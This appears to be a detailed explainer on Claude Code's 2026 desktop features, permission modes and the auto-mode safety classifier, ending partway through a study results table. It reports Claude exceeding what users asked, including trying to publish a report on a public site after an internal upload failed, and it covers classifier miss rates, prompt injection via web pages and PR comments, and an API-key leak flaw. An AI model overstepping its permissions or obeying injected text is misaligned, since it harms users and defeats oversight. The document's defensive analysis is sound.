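# Claude Code on the desktop: the February 2026 update that runs apps, reviews code, and fixes and merges pull requests

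## What Anthropic released in February 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands to carry it out. Claude Code started as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and Anthropic later added it to its desktop app. On 20 February 2026, Anthropic updated the desktop version so that, after writing code, the agent could also run the unfinished app and look at it, review its own changes, follow them through automatic tests on the code-hosting site GitHub, try to fix any failures, and merge the result into the project.

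Much of what the update handles is work around programming. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), on Anthropic's developer blog, lists what typically happens after a programmer proposes a change: an automated test fails, a reviewer sends back six comments, or a colleague's work conflicts with the new code. Each job is small but interrupts whatever the programmer has moved on to. In its February announcement, *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, Anthropic promised users less time on "the toil around code".

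### How a code change gets from an edit to a merge

Suppose a web shop wants to accept a 15% discount code. A customer who buys three items at $9.95 each has a basket of $29.85. The discount reduces that to $25.3725, so the shop should charge $25.37. But if the program discounts and rounds each item separately, each one costs $8.46 and the total is $25.38. It is easy to make this one-cent mistake and miss it when checking by eye.

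The shop's code is stored in a repository, which is a project folder plus the history of every change to it. A program called Git records this history. GitHub is a website where a team keeps a shared copy of the repository and discusses changes. The main branch is the version that everyone builds on. To keep the unfinished discount code feature out of it, the programmer opens a new branch, a separate line of work that starts as a copy of the main branch, and edits the files there.

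Git can show the edits as a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes. For the discount code, the diff might contain a box for typing the code, the discount calculation, and a message for expired codes. A colleague can read those few dozen lines without rereading all of the shop's code.

To know that the page works, the programmer has to run it as well as read the code. They start a development server, a program that runs the unfinished shop on their own machine while customers still see the old one. Then they open the unfinished shop in a browser, put three items in the basket, type in the discount code and check the total.

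Next the programmer commits the change, which saves it in Git's history, and pushes the branch, which uploads it to GitHub. They then open a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the changes to the main branch. In most projects, this starts the continuous integration (CI) checks, which are automatic tests or inspections that run on the PR. One of the shop's checks might fill a basket with three $9.95 items, apply the discount code and fail unless the total is $25.37. Another might only inspect the formatting. Meanwhile, colleagues read the diff and leave comments.

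When a check fails, the programmer corrects the code and pushes again, which reruns the checks. If a colleague has changed the same lines on the main branch in the meantime, the programmer must also resolve the conflict. Once the checks pass and the reviewers approve, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the discount code to the main branch. In many teams, the change reaches customers soon afterwards.

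### The desktop app and the terminal version

The most detailed record of the features near their release is Anthropic's documentation as archived on 7 March 2026, two weeks after the announcement. At that time the desktop app ran the same engine as the terminal version, with a graphical interface on top. Both read the same configuration files, so a user's instructions for a project applied in both. Each kept its own list of sessions. A session is one conversation with Claude Code, with its own history and project folder.

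The desktop app mostly added graphical features, including a diff view where the user could comment on single lines, an embedded browser for the running app, a sidebar with all open sessions, and a way to attach images and PDFs. The terminal version remained the better choice for starting Claude from scripts or reaching it through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock. It also ran on Linux, which the desktop app did not.

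VentureBeat tried the desktop app after Anthropic redesigned it on 14 April 2026. The reviewer liked the preview pane best because it removed the need for a separate browser window. The built-in terminal lagged behind typing, some third-party plugins did not show up, and running tests across several project folders was difficult. The reviewer concluded that companies would probably use the desktop app to manage and review work and the terminal to carry it out. This is one person's experience with the interface of a version two months newer than the February one, so it is not evidence of how well Claude reviews and fixes code.

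### The features in the announcement

The first feature was the app preview, which let Claude start a development server, show the running app inside the desktop window and look at the page. Claude could also read the console log, where a web page records its errors, and keep editing until the errors were gone. Previously, users had to open a browser and describe to Claude what was wrong. Now they could click on an element in the preview, such as the line with the basket's total, and attach a comment to it. The preview also worked for programs without a visible page, since Claude could send requests to a server and read its logs.

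A new "Review code" button in the diff view had Claude review the changes on the user's machine and leave comments beside the relevant lines. The user could answer a comment or ask Claude to make the correction. Anthropic described this as "a second set of eyes" before any code leaves the machine. It differs from review by a human colleague because Claude is checking its own work. If Claude misunderstood the shop's rounding rule when it wrote the calculation, it may well make the same mistake when it reviews the code.

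After the user opened a pull request on GitHub, a status bar in the session showed which CI checks had passed and which had failed, and the app sent a notification when the checks finished. The bar had switches for auto-fix and auto-merge. With auto-fix on, Claude read the output of a failing check, changed the code and tried again. With auto-merge on, Claude merged the pull request once all checks had passed, using a squash merge, which combines all the commits on a branch into one.

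Anthropic intended users to work on something else while this happened. A programmer could open the pull request for the discount code, start a second session for the shop's search page, and return later to find the pull request ready to merge or already merged. In projects that used Git, each session worked in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so the two sessions did not overwrite each other's changes.

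Users could also move a session from the terminal to the desktop app by typing `/desktop`, or from the desktop app to a remote machine by clicking "Continue with Claude Code on the web". They could then follow the remote session from a browser or a phone.

Anthropic made the update available "to all users". In practice this meant people with a paid plan (Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise) and a computer running macOS or Windows. Linux users got a beta of the desktop app around the start of July, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), the company's weekly digest of changes. Pull request monitoring had requirements of its own:

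- The project had to be on GitHub. A team that kept its code elsewhere could use the preview and the review but not the monitoring.
- The user had to install the GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line tool, and sign in to it. The desktop app used this tool to ask GitHub for the check results, and offered to install it when the user first tried to create a pull request.
- For auto-merge, the repository's own settings on GitHub had to allow automatic merging.

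The announcement contains no figures. Anthropic did not report how often auto-fix repairs a failing check, or how many bugs the review finds and misses.

### What happened without a request

According to Anthropic, the user has to enable both auto-fix and auto-merge, and with auto-fix on, Claude "attempts" to fix CI errors but may fail. The Decoder's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with desktop features* is less careful on these points. It says Claude watches pull requests in the background, "automatically fixes CI errors" and can merge on its own, which could easily lead readers to think that all of this runs by itself.

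Some steps ran without the user asking. Claude usually started the development server itself after editing files. Auto-verify, the setting that makes Claude test the running app after each edit, was on by default. The app also began to follow the checks as soon as there was a pull request. But the review started only when the user clicked the button, and the two switches in the status bar were off by default.

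With the default settings, work on the web shop would have gone roughly as follows. Claude writes the discount calculation, starts the shop on the user's machine, tries out the basket page and reports back. The user reads the diff, may click "Review code", and opens a pull request. The check that expects $25.37 finds $25.38 and fails. The status bar shows the failure, but Claude does nothing about it until the user turns on auto-fix or asks for a correction. Even if every check passes, the pull request stays open until somebody merges it or turns on auto-merge. In the permission mode that Anthropic recommended to new users, Claude also asked before it edited a file or ran a command.

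Still, a user who turned on both switches and went off to another task had agreed in advance to edits they had not seen, and to a merge whose timing depended on the checks. How safe that was depended largely on the checks. A shop with no test for the basket total could have merged the $25.38 version without anyone noticing.

### Names and defaults up to November 2026

Anthropic has since changed many of the labels and some of the defaults. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's weekly digests and *Desktop changelog* (2026), and the last column follows Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. Changes with no date in the middle column happened between March and November.

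| Feature | February–March 2026 | Changes in between | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App preview | Preview panel | 6–10 July: built-in browser that also opens outside sites | Browser pane |
| Auto-verify | On | None | On |
| Review before pushing | "Review code" button | 18–22 May: `/code-review` command | `/code-review` |
| Auto-fix | Off until the user turns it on; for failing CI checks | 28 April: receives review comments too; 8 May: replies to the comments it deals with | Off until the user turns it on; for failing CI checks and, in local sessions, review comments |
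| Auto-merge | "Auto-merge", off until the user turns it on | New name, no date | "Merge when ready", off until the user turns it on |
| Separate worktree for each session | On in Git projects | New default, no date | Off |
| Permission modes | "Ask permissions", "Auto accept edits", "Plan mode" | 23–27 March: auto mode as a research preview; 14 August: auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | "Manual", "Accept edits", "Plan", "Auto" |
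| Sending a session to the cloud | "Continue with Claude Code on the web" | New name, no date | "Open in", then "Cloud" |

Most of these rows matter only to someone who is following an old tutorial and cannot find a button. Two of the new defaults change how Claude works unless the user changes the settings. On most paid plans, new sessions now start in auto mode, where a separate automatic check, called a classifier, screens Claude's actions in place of the user. Claude therefore asks for permission much less often than in the mode Anthropic recommended to beginners in March. Worktrees are also now off by default, so Claude edits the project folder itself instead of a separate copy. A programmer who opens one session for the discount code and another for the search page must turn on worktrees to keep both sessions from working on the same files.

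Auto-fix and auto-merge are still off until the user turns them on. Claude Ship, a newer Anthropic tool described in the company's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), can also approve pull requests where a team's policy allows it.

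## Choosing where Claude works and what it may do without asking

Before sending the first message in the desktop app, the user chooses an environment, a project folder, a permission mode and an AI model from a row of controls under the prompt box. Git projects also have a Worktree switch. The environment is the machine Claude runs on, and it largely determines which files and programs a mistake could damage. The permission mode determines how much Claude does without asking.

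### On the user's computer, in the cloud or over SSH

A local session runs on the user's own computer and works directly on the files there. It is the obvious choice for the discount code because the shop already runs on that machine, the user can try the code in the app's browser, and Claude can build on uncommitted edits. However, Claude can also reach the rest of the computer. A mistaken command could delete another project's files or use a password stored for that project, so the permission mode matters most in local sessions.

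A cloud session runs on a remote virtual machine, which Anthropic manages by default. It keeps running after the user closes the laptop and can work on several repositories at once. It counts towards the plan's usage limits, with no extra charge for the machine. A destructive command affects the virtual machine, not the user's own files. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials on its servers and adds them to requests outside the virtual machine, so Claude can push a branch without holding the credentials. Since August, a public beta has let Team and Enterprise customers run cloud sessions on their own infrastructure.

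A programmer can easily start a cloud session from an outdated version of the code. The virtual machine normally copies the repository from GitHub, so if the programmer fixed the rounding rule this morning but has not pushed the fix, Claude works from the old rule. Some organisations cannot use cloud sessions, including those with Anthropic's Zero Data Retention arrangement or its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

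SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer. An SSH session suits a project that only runs on a particular server, perhaps because of its hardware or installed software, but the user gives up several features from the February announcement. According to Anthropic, Claude cannot open the app in the browser pane or test it after each edit, and "Merge when ready" does not work. If colleagues use the same server, a mistake can also interrupt their work. Windows users can also use WSL, which runs the session in a Linux system inside Windows.

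### A separate worktree or the project folder

Worktrees are now off by default, so Claude works in the project folder itself. This is convenient for a single task because Claude's edits appear at once in the user's editor and there is no second copy to keep track of. But two sessions in the same folder can interfere with each other. If one session adds the discount box to the basket page while another adds a search field to the same page, each can overwrite the other's lines. A half-finished edit in one session can also make a test fail in the other, and Claude may then try to repair code that was never broken. Even if nothing breaks, both features end up in the same diff.

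Turning on Worktree avoids this, but a new worktree leaves out files that Git ignores, such as the `.env` file in which many projects keep passwords and settings. The shop may therefore fail to start until the user lists that file in a file called `.worktreeinclude`. The user can also lose work. Archiving a session removes it from the sidebar, and if the app warns about uncommitted changes and the user clicks "Archive anyway", those changes are lost. After a pull request from the session merges, the app can also delete, without asking, new files that Git does not track yet. Committing everything worth keeping before the merge prevents both losses.

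### The permission modes

The table combines the names in the desktop app with the descriptions in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Mode | Name in March 2026 | What Claude does without asking | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Ask permissions | Reads files | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Auto accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | Work where the user reads the diff afterwards |
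| Plan | Plan mode | Reads files and runs commands that the classifier approves, but makes no edits until the user accepts a plan | Large changes |
| Auto | None; launched on 24 March | Almost everything, unless the classifier blocks it | Long tasks |
| Bypass permissions | Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no classifier | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Manual gives the user the most control and the most interruptions. Accept edits removes most of them during ordinary programming. Despite its name, it also lets Claude delete files in the project folder without asking, and Git can only restore committed files.

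In Plan mode, the user approves an approach, such as where the discount calculation should go, before Claude changes anything. People seem to take this decision more seriously than single permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action.

Anthropic recommends Bypass permissions only in isolated environments without internet access, where Claude cannot damage the host machine, and warns that the mode gives no protection against unintended actions. It appears as an option only after the user enables it in the app's settings. Cloud sessions offer only Accept edits, Plan and Auto.

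Users can add permission rules on top of any mode. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command, even in Bypass permissions mode. The desktop app remembers the last mode picked for each folder, except Plan, so users may want to check the selector before their first message. Asking Claude in the chat to switch modes has no effect.

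### How auto mode screens an action

Suppose Claude has corrected the shop's rounding and now wants to run a command. In auto mode, as of November 2026, the action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code looks for a permission rule that matches. A narrow allow rule, such as one for the shop's test command, normally settles the matter. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, for example one that permits any Python program, because nearly any command could slip through them.
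2. If no rule applies, Claude may read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Some sensitive files are excluded, including Git's internal data and Claude Code's own settings.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, a separate AI model. These include shell commands, network requests and edits outside the project folder. The classifier compares the action with a list of rules and with what the user asked for.
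4. If the classifier allows the action, Claude carries it out. If not, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the app goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has taken. It does not receive Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic explains in a March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that Claude might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that hostile text in a web page could influence it directly. As a result, if the user writes "cancel my job" and Claude picks a job number from a list, the classifier cannot check whether the number came from the list or Claude made it up.

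The version described in March worked in two passes to save time. The fast first pass produced only a yes or no and leaned towards blocking. Flagged actions went to a slower second pass, in which the model reasoned before deciding.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history on GitHub. It also blocks Claude from switching off CI checks, approving its own pull request, or merging one that no human has approved. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

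The default for pushing code has loosened since the launch. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions to block. By November, the classifier allowed Claude to push to any ordinary branch of the project, including main. Any rules a repository has set through GitHub's branch protection still apply, but a small team that has never set them up could end up with unreviewed code on main. An ask rule for `git push` makes Claude request approval before pushing.

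Users can also set limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I've read it", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. Such an instruction is less reliable than a deny rule, because Claude Code summarises older messages in long sessions and the instruction may be lost. Permission has to be specific. For example, a user who writes "you can force-push" must also name the branch.

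### How often people and the classifier miss a dangerous action

In the March post, Anthropic published three error rates for the classifier. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to an outsider. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. This last test is the more realistic of the two that used dangerous actions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

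In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to a force push.

The newer figures date from August and compare the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through six that they had refused, which leaves 110 that neither stopped.

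The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer working on a real customer database may well be more careful, but would have to do several times better than the testers to match the classifier.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not a random sample, an AI model graded the harm, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

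The classifier did worse in a test designed to defeat it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally attempt, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

### How auto mode became the default, and the objections

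Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview for Team plans on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At launch, Anthropic still advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, starting the following week. By November auto mode was also the default on Enterprise plans for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, except for organisations with the HIPAA configuration. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, but some were asked once if they wanted to switch.

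Anthropic's main argument is that people stop reading the prompts. Users approved 93% of them according to the March post and 97% according to the August one. These figures alone prove little, since most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The experiment with the testers is much better evidence.

The second argument is that many users were already skipping permission prompts. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in Bypass permissions mode, and almost half of active terminal users had written allow rules for shell commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly any command run. Auto mode adds a check for these users, who had hardly any before.

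Anthropic also wants Claude to work longer without stopping. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is more convenient, but a mistake the classifier misses can also go unnoticed for longer.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he is less confident than Anthropic in auto mode. He points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results.

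Willison had raised a more basic objection when auto mode launched in March. An AI model does not always give the same answer, so nobody can be certain it will block a given action. He prefers a sandbox, a closed-off area where fixed rules limit which files and network connections a program can use. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands on macOS and Linux, and users can combine it with auto mode to limit the damage when the classifier makes a mistake. The sandbox takes more effort to set up because the user has to grant access to whatever the project needs.

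Whether auto mode is safer therefore depends on what it replaces. For someone who approves prompts without reading them, the evidence strongly favours the classifier. In March, Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every command, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A user can also combine the two approaches by working in auto mode and adding ask rules for the few commands that could do lasting harm. People are more likely to read prompts if they see two a day instead of a hundred.

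### Text that Claude may mistake for an instruction

The user's request and the material Claude reads both reach the model as text, and the model can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, somebody places text in a web page, file or comment, hoping an AI agent will treat it as an instruction. Suppose Claude visits a parcel company's website to look up delivery prices for the shop. If an attacker has hidden a sentence on the page telling AI agents to send the shop's passwords to the attacker, Claude might obey it. Willison worries more about this than about accidental damage.

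In auto mode, a separate scanner checks the pages, files and command results that Claude reads. If something looks like an injection, the scanner adds a warning before Claude receives the text. If Claude follows the hidden instruction anyway, the classifier can still block the resulting action, such as sending passwords to an unknown address.

The app's built-in browser has some defences of its own, which Anthropic describes in the documentation for the desktop app:

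- **Site approvals.** The first time Claude acts on an external site, the user chooses "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Deny". Every site needs its own approval, and so does every subdomain. The shop's development server needs none.
- **Checks on actions.** When Claude clicks or types on an external page, a classifier checks the action in every permission mode. If it flags the action, the user gets a prompt, even in Auto or Bypass permissions.
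- **A separate profile.** The built-in browser starts without the saved logins and history of the user's personal browser, so a hijacked agent cannot simply open the user's email. This protection shrinks once the user signs in to sites inside the built-in browser, which the app allows.
- **Actions that need the user.** Even on an approved site, Claude does not buy anything, create an account or get past a CAPTCHA without the user's input.

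Comments on pull requests can also carry an injection, which is one reason Claude automatically replies only to certain authors in local sessions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these attacks, and the company tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. In Bypass permissions, without the extra checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models rather than auto mode. The attackers tuned their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against a current model might do better. The test used its own connection to the browser, so it did not measure the desktop app's safeguards.

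Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell Claude to install. Installing it looks like routine work, and by default the classifier allows Claude to install packages that the project lists. A sandbox that restricts network access would help more, since a malicious package that cannot reach the internet cannot send out any data it steals.

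The safeguards can also have bugs. Claude Code lets a team write hooks, which are custom checks that run at set moments, such as before Claude carries out an action. Some hooks are plain-English instructions, such as to block certain commands. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw that made these hooks allow actions they should have blocked. On the same day, it added an option for hooks that run a program or call a web address. If a team turns it on, Claude Code blocks the action when the hook crashes or takes too long, instead of letting it through.

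A more serious flaw became public at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to the newsletter This week in Claude (*Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default*, 2026), a GitHub issue could make Claude Code leak its API key when it ran in a project's automatic checks. The key is a secret code that gives access to a paid Anthropic account. The flaw, CVE-2026-54316, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

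### What administrators can decide for everyone

On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can make many of these choices for the whole organisation through managed settings, which individual users cannot override. The `defaultMode` setting determines the mode in which sessions start, but people can still switch to auto mode afterwards. To remove auto mode, the administrator has to set `disableAutoMode`. The `disableBypassPermissionsMode` setting removes Bypass permissions.

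If an organisation keeps auto mode, its administrators can list the company's repositories, storage and internal services for the classifier. Without this list, the classifier treats everything except the current project and its usual GitHub address as external, and may block routine work. Administrators can also specify actions that the classifier must never approve, whatever the user writes.

One setting for the built-in browser lets people visit external sites but stops Claude from reading or using them, and a stricter one blocks external sites for both. Administrators can also turn off local or cloud sessions entirely.

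Since 30 October, another setting has stopped Claude's file-editing tools from changing anything outside the project's folders, in every permission mode. It does not cover shell commands, which can also write files, so an organisation that wants to block all changes outside those folders needs the sandbox too.

### Moving a session from the terminal to the desktop and the cloud

Moving a conversation from the terminal to the desktop app is simple because both run on the same computer and use the same files. The user types `/desktop` in the terminal or, since late August, `/resume` in the desktop app, and the full conversation carries over.

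To move a local session to the cloud, the user opens the session menu in the desktop app and selects "Open in", then "Cloud". Anthropic carries over a summary of the conversation, so early details may be lost. If the user mentioned only once that the shop rounds the basket total and not each item, it is safer to repeat this or add it to the project's instructions. Before the move, the app shows whether the files will move too and whether it will archive the local session. Plugins installed in the desktop app do not move, nor do skills (reusable instructions for Claude) that the user keeps only on the computer. Sessions that run over SSH or in WSL cannot move to the cloud this way.

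Users can't move an existing terminal session directly to the cloud. The command `claude --cloud` starts a new session with a new task, so to keep the conversation the user has to open it in the desktop app first. If the project has no copy on GitHub, `claude --cloud` uploads it from the user's computer, including uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out such changes if the file's name suggests that it contains passwords or keys, but on Windows it uploads them.

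The user runs `claude --teleport` to bring a cloud session back to the terminal. This creates a second copy of the session, and new work in the terminal does not appear in the cloud version. Remote Control lets the user check on a local session from a phone or other device while Claude keeps working on the computer.

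## Running the app and having Claude check its own changes

With auto-verify on, Claude tests each edit in the desktop app's built-in browser before telling the user the work is finished. This can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in a diff, such as a button that does nothing.

### One round of checking

For the web shop, a round looks roughly like this:

1. Claude works out which command starts the development server and saves it in a file called `.claude/launch.json`. In later rounds it reuses the file.
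2. It runs the command and opens the shop in the Browser pane.
3. It takes a screenshot and inspects the DOM, the browser's internal description of the page. The screenshot shows layout problems, such as a discount box that covers the total. The DOM contains the exact text of the total.
4. It reads the browser's console and the server's log for errors.
5. It clicks and fills in forms as a customer would, for example by putting three items in the basket and typing in a discount code.
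6. If something is wrong, it edits the code and checks the page again. Otherwise it reports back.

Claude normally takes two or three rounds to adjust a page to match a design, according to *give claude a feedback loop*, a lesson from Anthropic's online courses.

Each check takes time and counts toward the plan's limits, so a user may want to turn auto-verify off for small text changes, or during a large rewrite when the app cannot start. The switch is in the Browser pane's menu. Adding `"autoVerify": false` to `launch.json` turns it off for the whole project, including for colleagues who share the file. Claude can still test the app when the user asks.

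### The launch.json file

In a simple project, the user may never need to open `launch.json`. The shop is more complicated because it has two servers. The front end delivers the pages that customers see, and the API, which has no pages of its own, supplies the front end with products and prices. The file below starts both servers and follows an example in Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reference for the desktop app.

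```json
{
  "version": "0.0.1",
  "configurations": [
    {
      "name": "storefront",
      "runtimeExecutable": "npm",
      "runtimeArgs": ["run", "dev"],
      "cwd": "storefront",
      "port": 3000,
      "autoPort": true
    },
    {
      "name": "shop-api",
      "runtimeExecutable": "npm",
      "runtimeArgs": ["run", "start"],
      "cwd": "api",
      "port": 8080,
      "env": { "NODE_ENV": "development" },
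      "autoPort": false
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `version` | The same in all of Anthropic's examples, so the user can leave it alone |
| `configurations` | The list of servers |
| `name` | A unique name for the server |
| `runtimeExecutable` and `runtimeArgs` | The command and its arguments, here `npm run dev` and `npm run start` |
| `cwd` | The folder in which to run the command, relative to the project's main folder |
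| `port` | The number that distinguishes this server from others on the same computer; 3000 if the field is missing |
| `env` | Extra settings for the server, here one that many JavaScript programs use to recognise a development version |
| `autoPort` | Whether Claude may choose another port if this one is taken |

### Ports, passwords and servers that are already running

If another project on the computer already uses port 3000, Claude picks a free port, because `autoPort` is `true` for the front end. Claude passes the new number to the server in the `PORT` variable. The server has to read that variable or take its port from an argument in `runtimeArgs`, which Claude can rewrite.

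The API has to stay on port 8080 because the front end sends its requests there. If it moved, the page would open without any products. With `autoPort` set to `false`, Claude reports an error instead of moving it. A server also needs a fixed port if a login service sends users back to a specific address. If the API only accepts requests from certain addresses, the front end should keep its port too.

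If the field is missing, Claude usually picks a free port. But if a server starts through a script that hardcodes the port or that Claude cannot inspect, the server won't start unless `runtimeArgs` also contains the port.

The shop's API also needs a password for the product database. It should not go in `env`, because teams normally commit `launch.json` to the repository. The user can set the password in the shell profile (a file of command-line settings) on macOS and Linux, or in the system environment variables on Windows. The desktop app also has an editor that stores local environment variables encrypted, though some users do not have access to it. The user has to restart the app after using any of these methods. Anthropic warns that development servers do not receive variables from a saved environment or from `~/.claude/settings.json`. A password stored in either place may work when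 Claude runs a command but be missing when the shop starts.

Some programmers prefer to start the server themselves, for instance because it takes several minutes. An entry with an address and no command connects the preview to that server:

```json
{
  "name": "running-shop",
  "url": "http://localhost:3000"
}
```

The address of a server on the user's own machine cannot include a particular page, so the user asks Claude to go to the basket once the shop is open. The port in the address must match the entry's `port`.

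### The empty discount field

Suppose Claude has written the discount calculation like this:

```js
const rates = { SAVE15: 0.15 };
const rate = rates[code];
const total = Math.round(basket * (1 - rate) * 100) / 100;
```

With the code SAVE15 and a basket of $29.85, the total is correctly $25.37. But most customers have no code, and an empty field matches nothing in the list, so `rate` has no value. In JavaScript, subtracting a missing value from 1 gives `NaN` ("not a number"), so the customer sees "Total: $NaN".

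Claude notices this when it opens the basket before typing in a code. The screenshot shows the faulty total, and the DOM contains the text "$NaN". The console is empty because JavaScript does not treat this calculation as an error, so an agent that only read the logs would miss the problem.

Claude follows the total back to the second line of the code and changes it:

```js
const rate = rates[code] ?? 0;
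```

The added part sets the rate to zero if the code is not in the list. Claude then reloads the basket with an empty field and reads a total of $29.85. It types in SAVE15 and reads $25.37, so the discount still works. It then clears the field and checks that the total returns to $29.85.

These checks don't cover a customer who types SAVE51 by mistake. That customer now pays full price and sees no message, and Claude cannot tell from the page whether the shop's owner wants this. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on a similar problem. In that task, clearing a date field should remove the chosen date, but typing an invalid date should leave the old one in place, so a repair that removes the date in both cases fails.

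### When the preview does not work

| Problem | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong folder: the session started in a parent folder | Claude finds no server | Start the session in the shop's own folder, or add the server to `launch.json` with the right `cwd` |
| Port conflict | The server stays stopped, or the page opens on a new port and cannot reach the API | Free the port or change `autoPort` |
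| Missing environment variable | The server stops while starting, or the page opens without products | Set the variable where development servers can read it, then restart the app; in a worktree, also check that the `.env` file is there |
| Slow rebuild | The page still shows the old version after an edit | Wait until the server has finished rebuilding, then reload |
| SSH session | Claude has no browser tools, and the Dev servers menu is missing | Start the server on the remote machine and look at the app yourself |

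A slow rebuild can be the most misleading of these. If Claude has already fixed the NaN error but the browser still shows the old page, the fix seems to have failed, and Claude may start changing correct code. If two fixes in a row have no visible effect, it is worth asking Claude to check that the server has loaded the new code before making more edits.

In an SSH session, the user can view the remote shop on their own computer by forwarding its port. For example, `ssh -L 3000:localhost:3000 user@server` makes the server's port 3000 available as port 3000 on the user's computer. The user then has to describe any fault to Claude, but Claude can still run the project's automatic tests on the remote machine.

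### What a successful check leaves open

If Claude opens the basket and finds the right total, then the steps it tried worked, in this browser and with the data on this machine. Several kinds of error can remain:

- **Untried paths.** Claude may test one valid code and never try an expired one, or remove an item after applying the discount.
- **Other browsers and screens.** The discount box may work in the Browser pane and cover the "Pay" button in Safari or on a small phone.
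- **Real data.** A test shop with three products will not reveal that the live shop has an item priced at zero, or that the page takes ten seconds to load with 40,000 products.
- **Movement.** A single screenshot cannot show whether an animation runs at the right speed. In one of the set-ups in *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex therefore recorded its own page and compared the frames with the original.
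- **Saved results.** The page may show $25.37 while the order in the database contains $29.85. Claude can check this by requesting the order from the API.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the mismatch between displayed and stored results as a common blind spot. Another is a plausible value that nobody has compared with the right answer. The $25.38 total is an example, since Claude would accept it if it had misunderstood the rounding rule. Under the paper's instructions, a checking agent works out the expected answer from the specification, without reusing the calculation it is checking. For the shop, this means the user should write down the rounding rule and at least one correct total before Claude starts.

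A screenshot alone is weak evidence that a page works. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 coding-agent systems by giving them designs for web and mobile apps, then using a program to find the required elements and try them. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower on whether the elements worked than on whether they were there. The tests found unresponsive controls in 90.1% of the audited web apps. Claude should therefore click through the basket as well as look at it.

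The agent can also misjudge what it sees. In *WebGen-Agent* (2025), an AI model scored screenshots and click-through tests of generated websites. Human checkers judged 93–96% of the screenshot scores and 89–93% of the click-through scores accurate. The true accuracy may be lower because the checkers saw each score before judging it, but current models are much stronger than the ones in this study.

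### Studies of agents that can see the app

The most direct comparison is the one by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026. They gave AI models 105 programming tasks, 36 of them in web development, under two conditions. In the first, the model could read and edit the code, run it, and read the output. In the second, it could also take screenshots and use the app with a mouse and keyboard. Hidden tests then checked whether the requested change worked and whether the rest of the app still did. The results for the web tasks were:

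| Model | Tasks solved with code only | Tasks solved with screenshots and clicking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 19.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | 55.6% |
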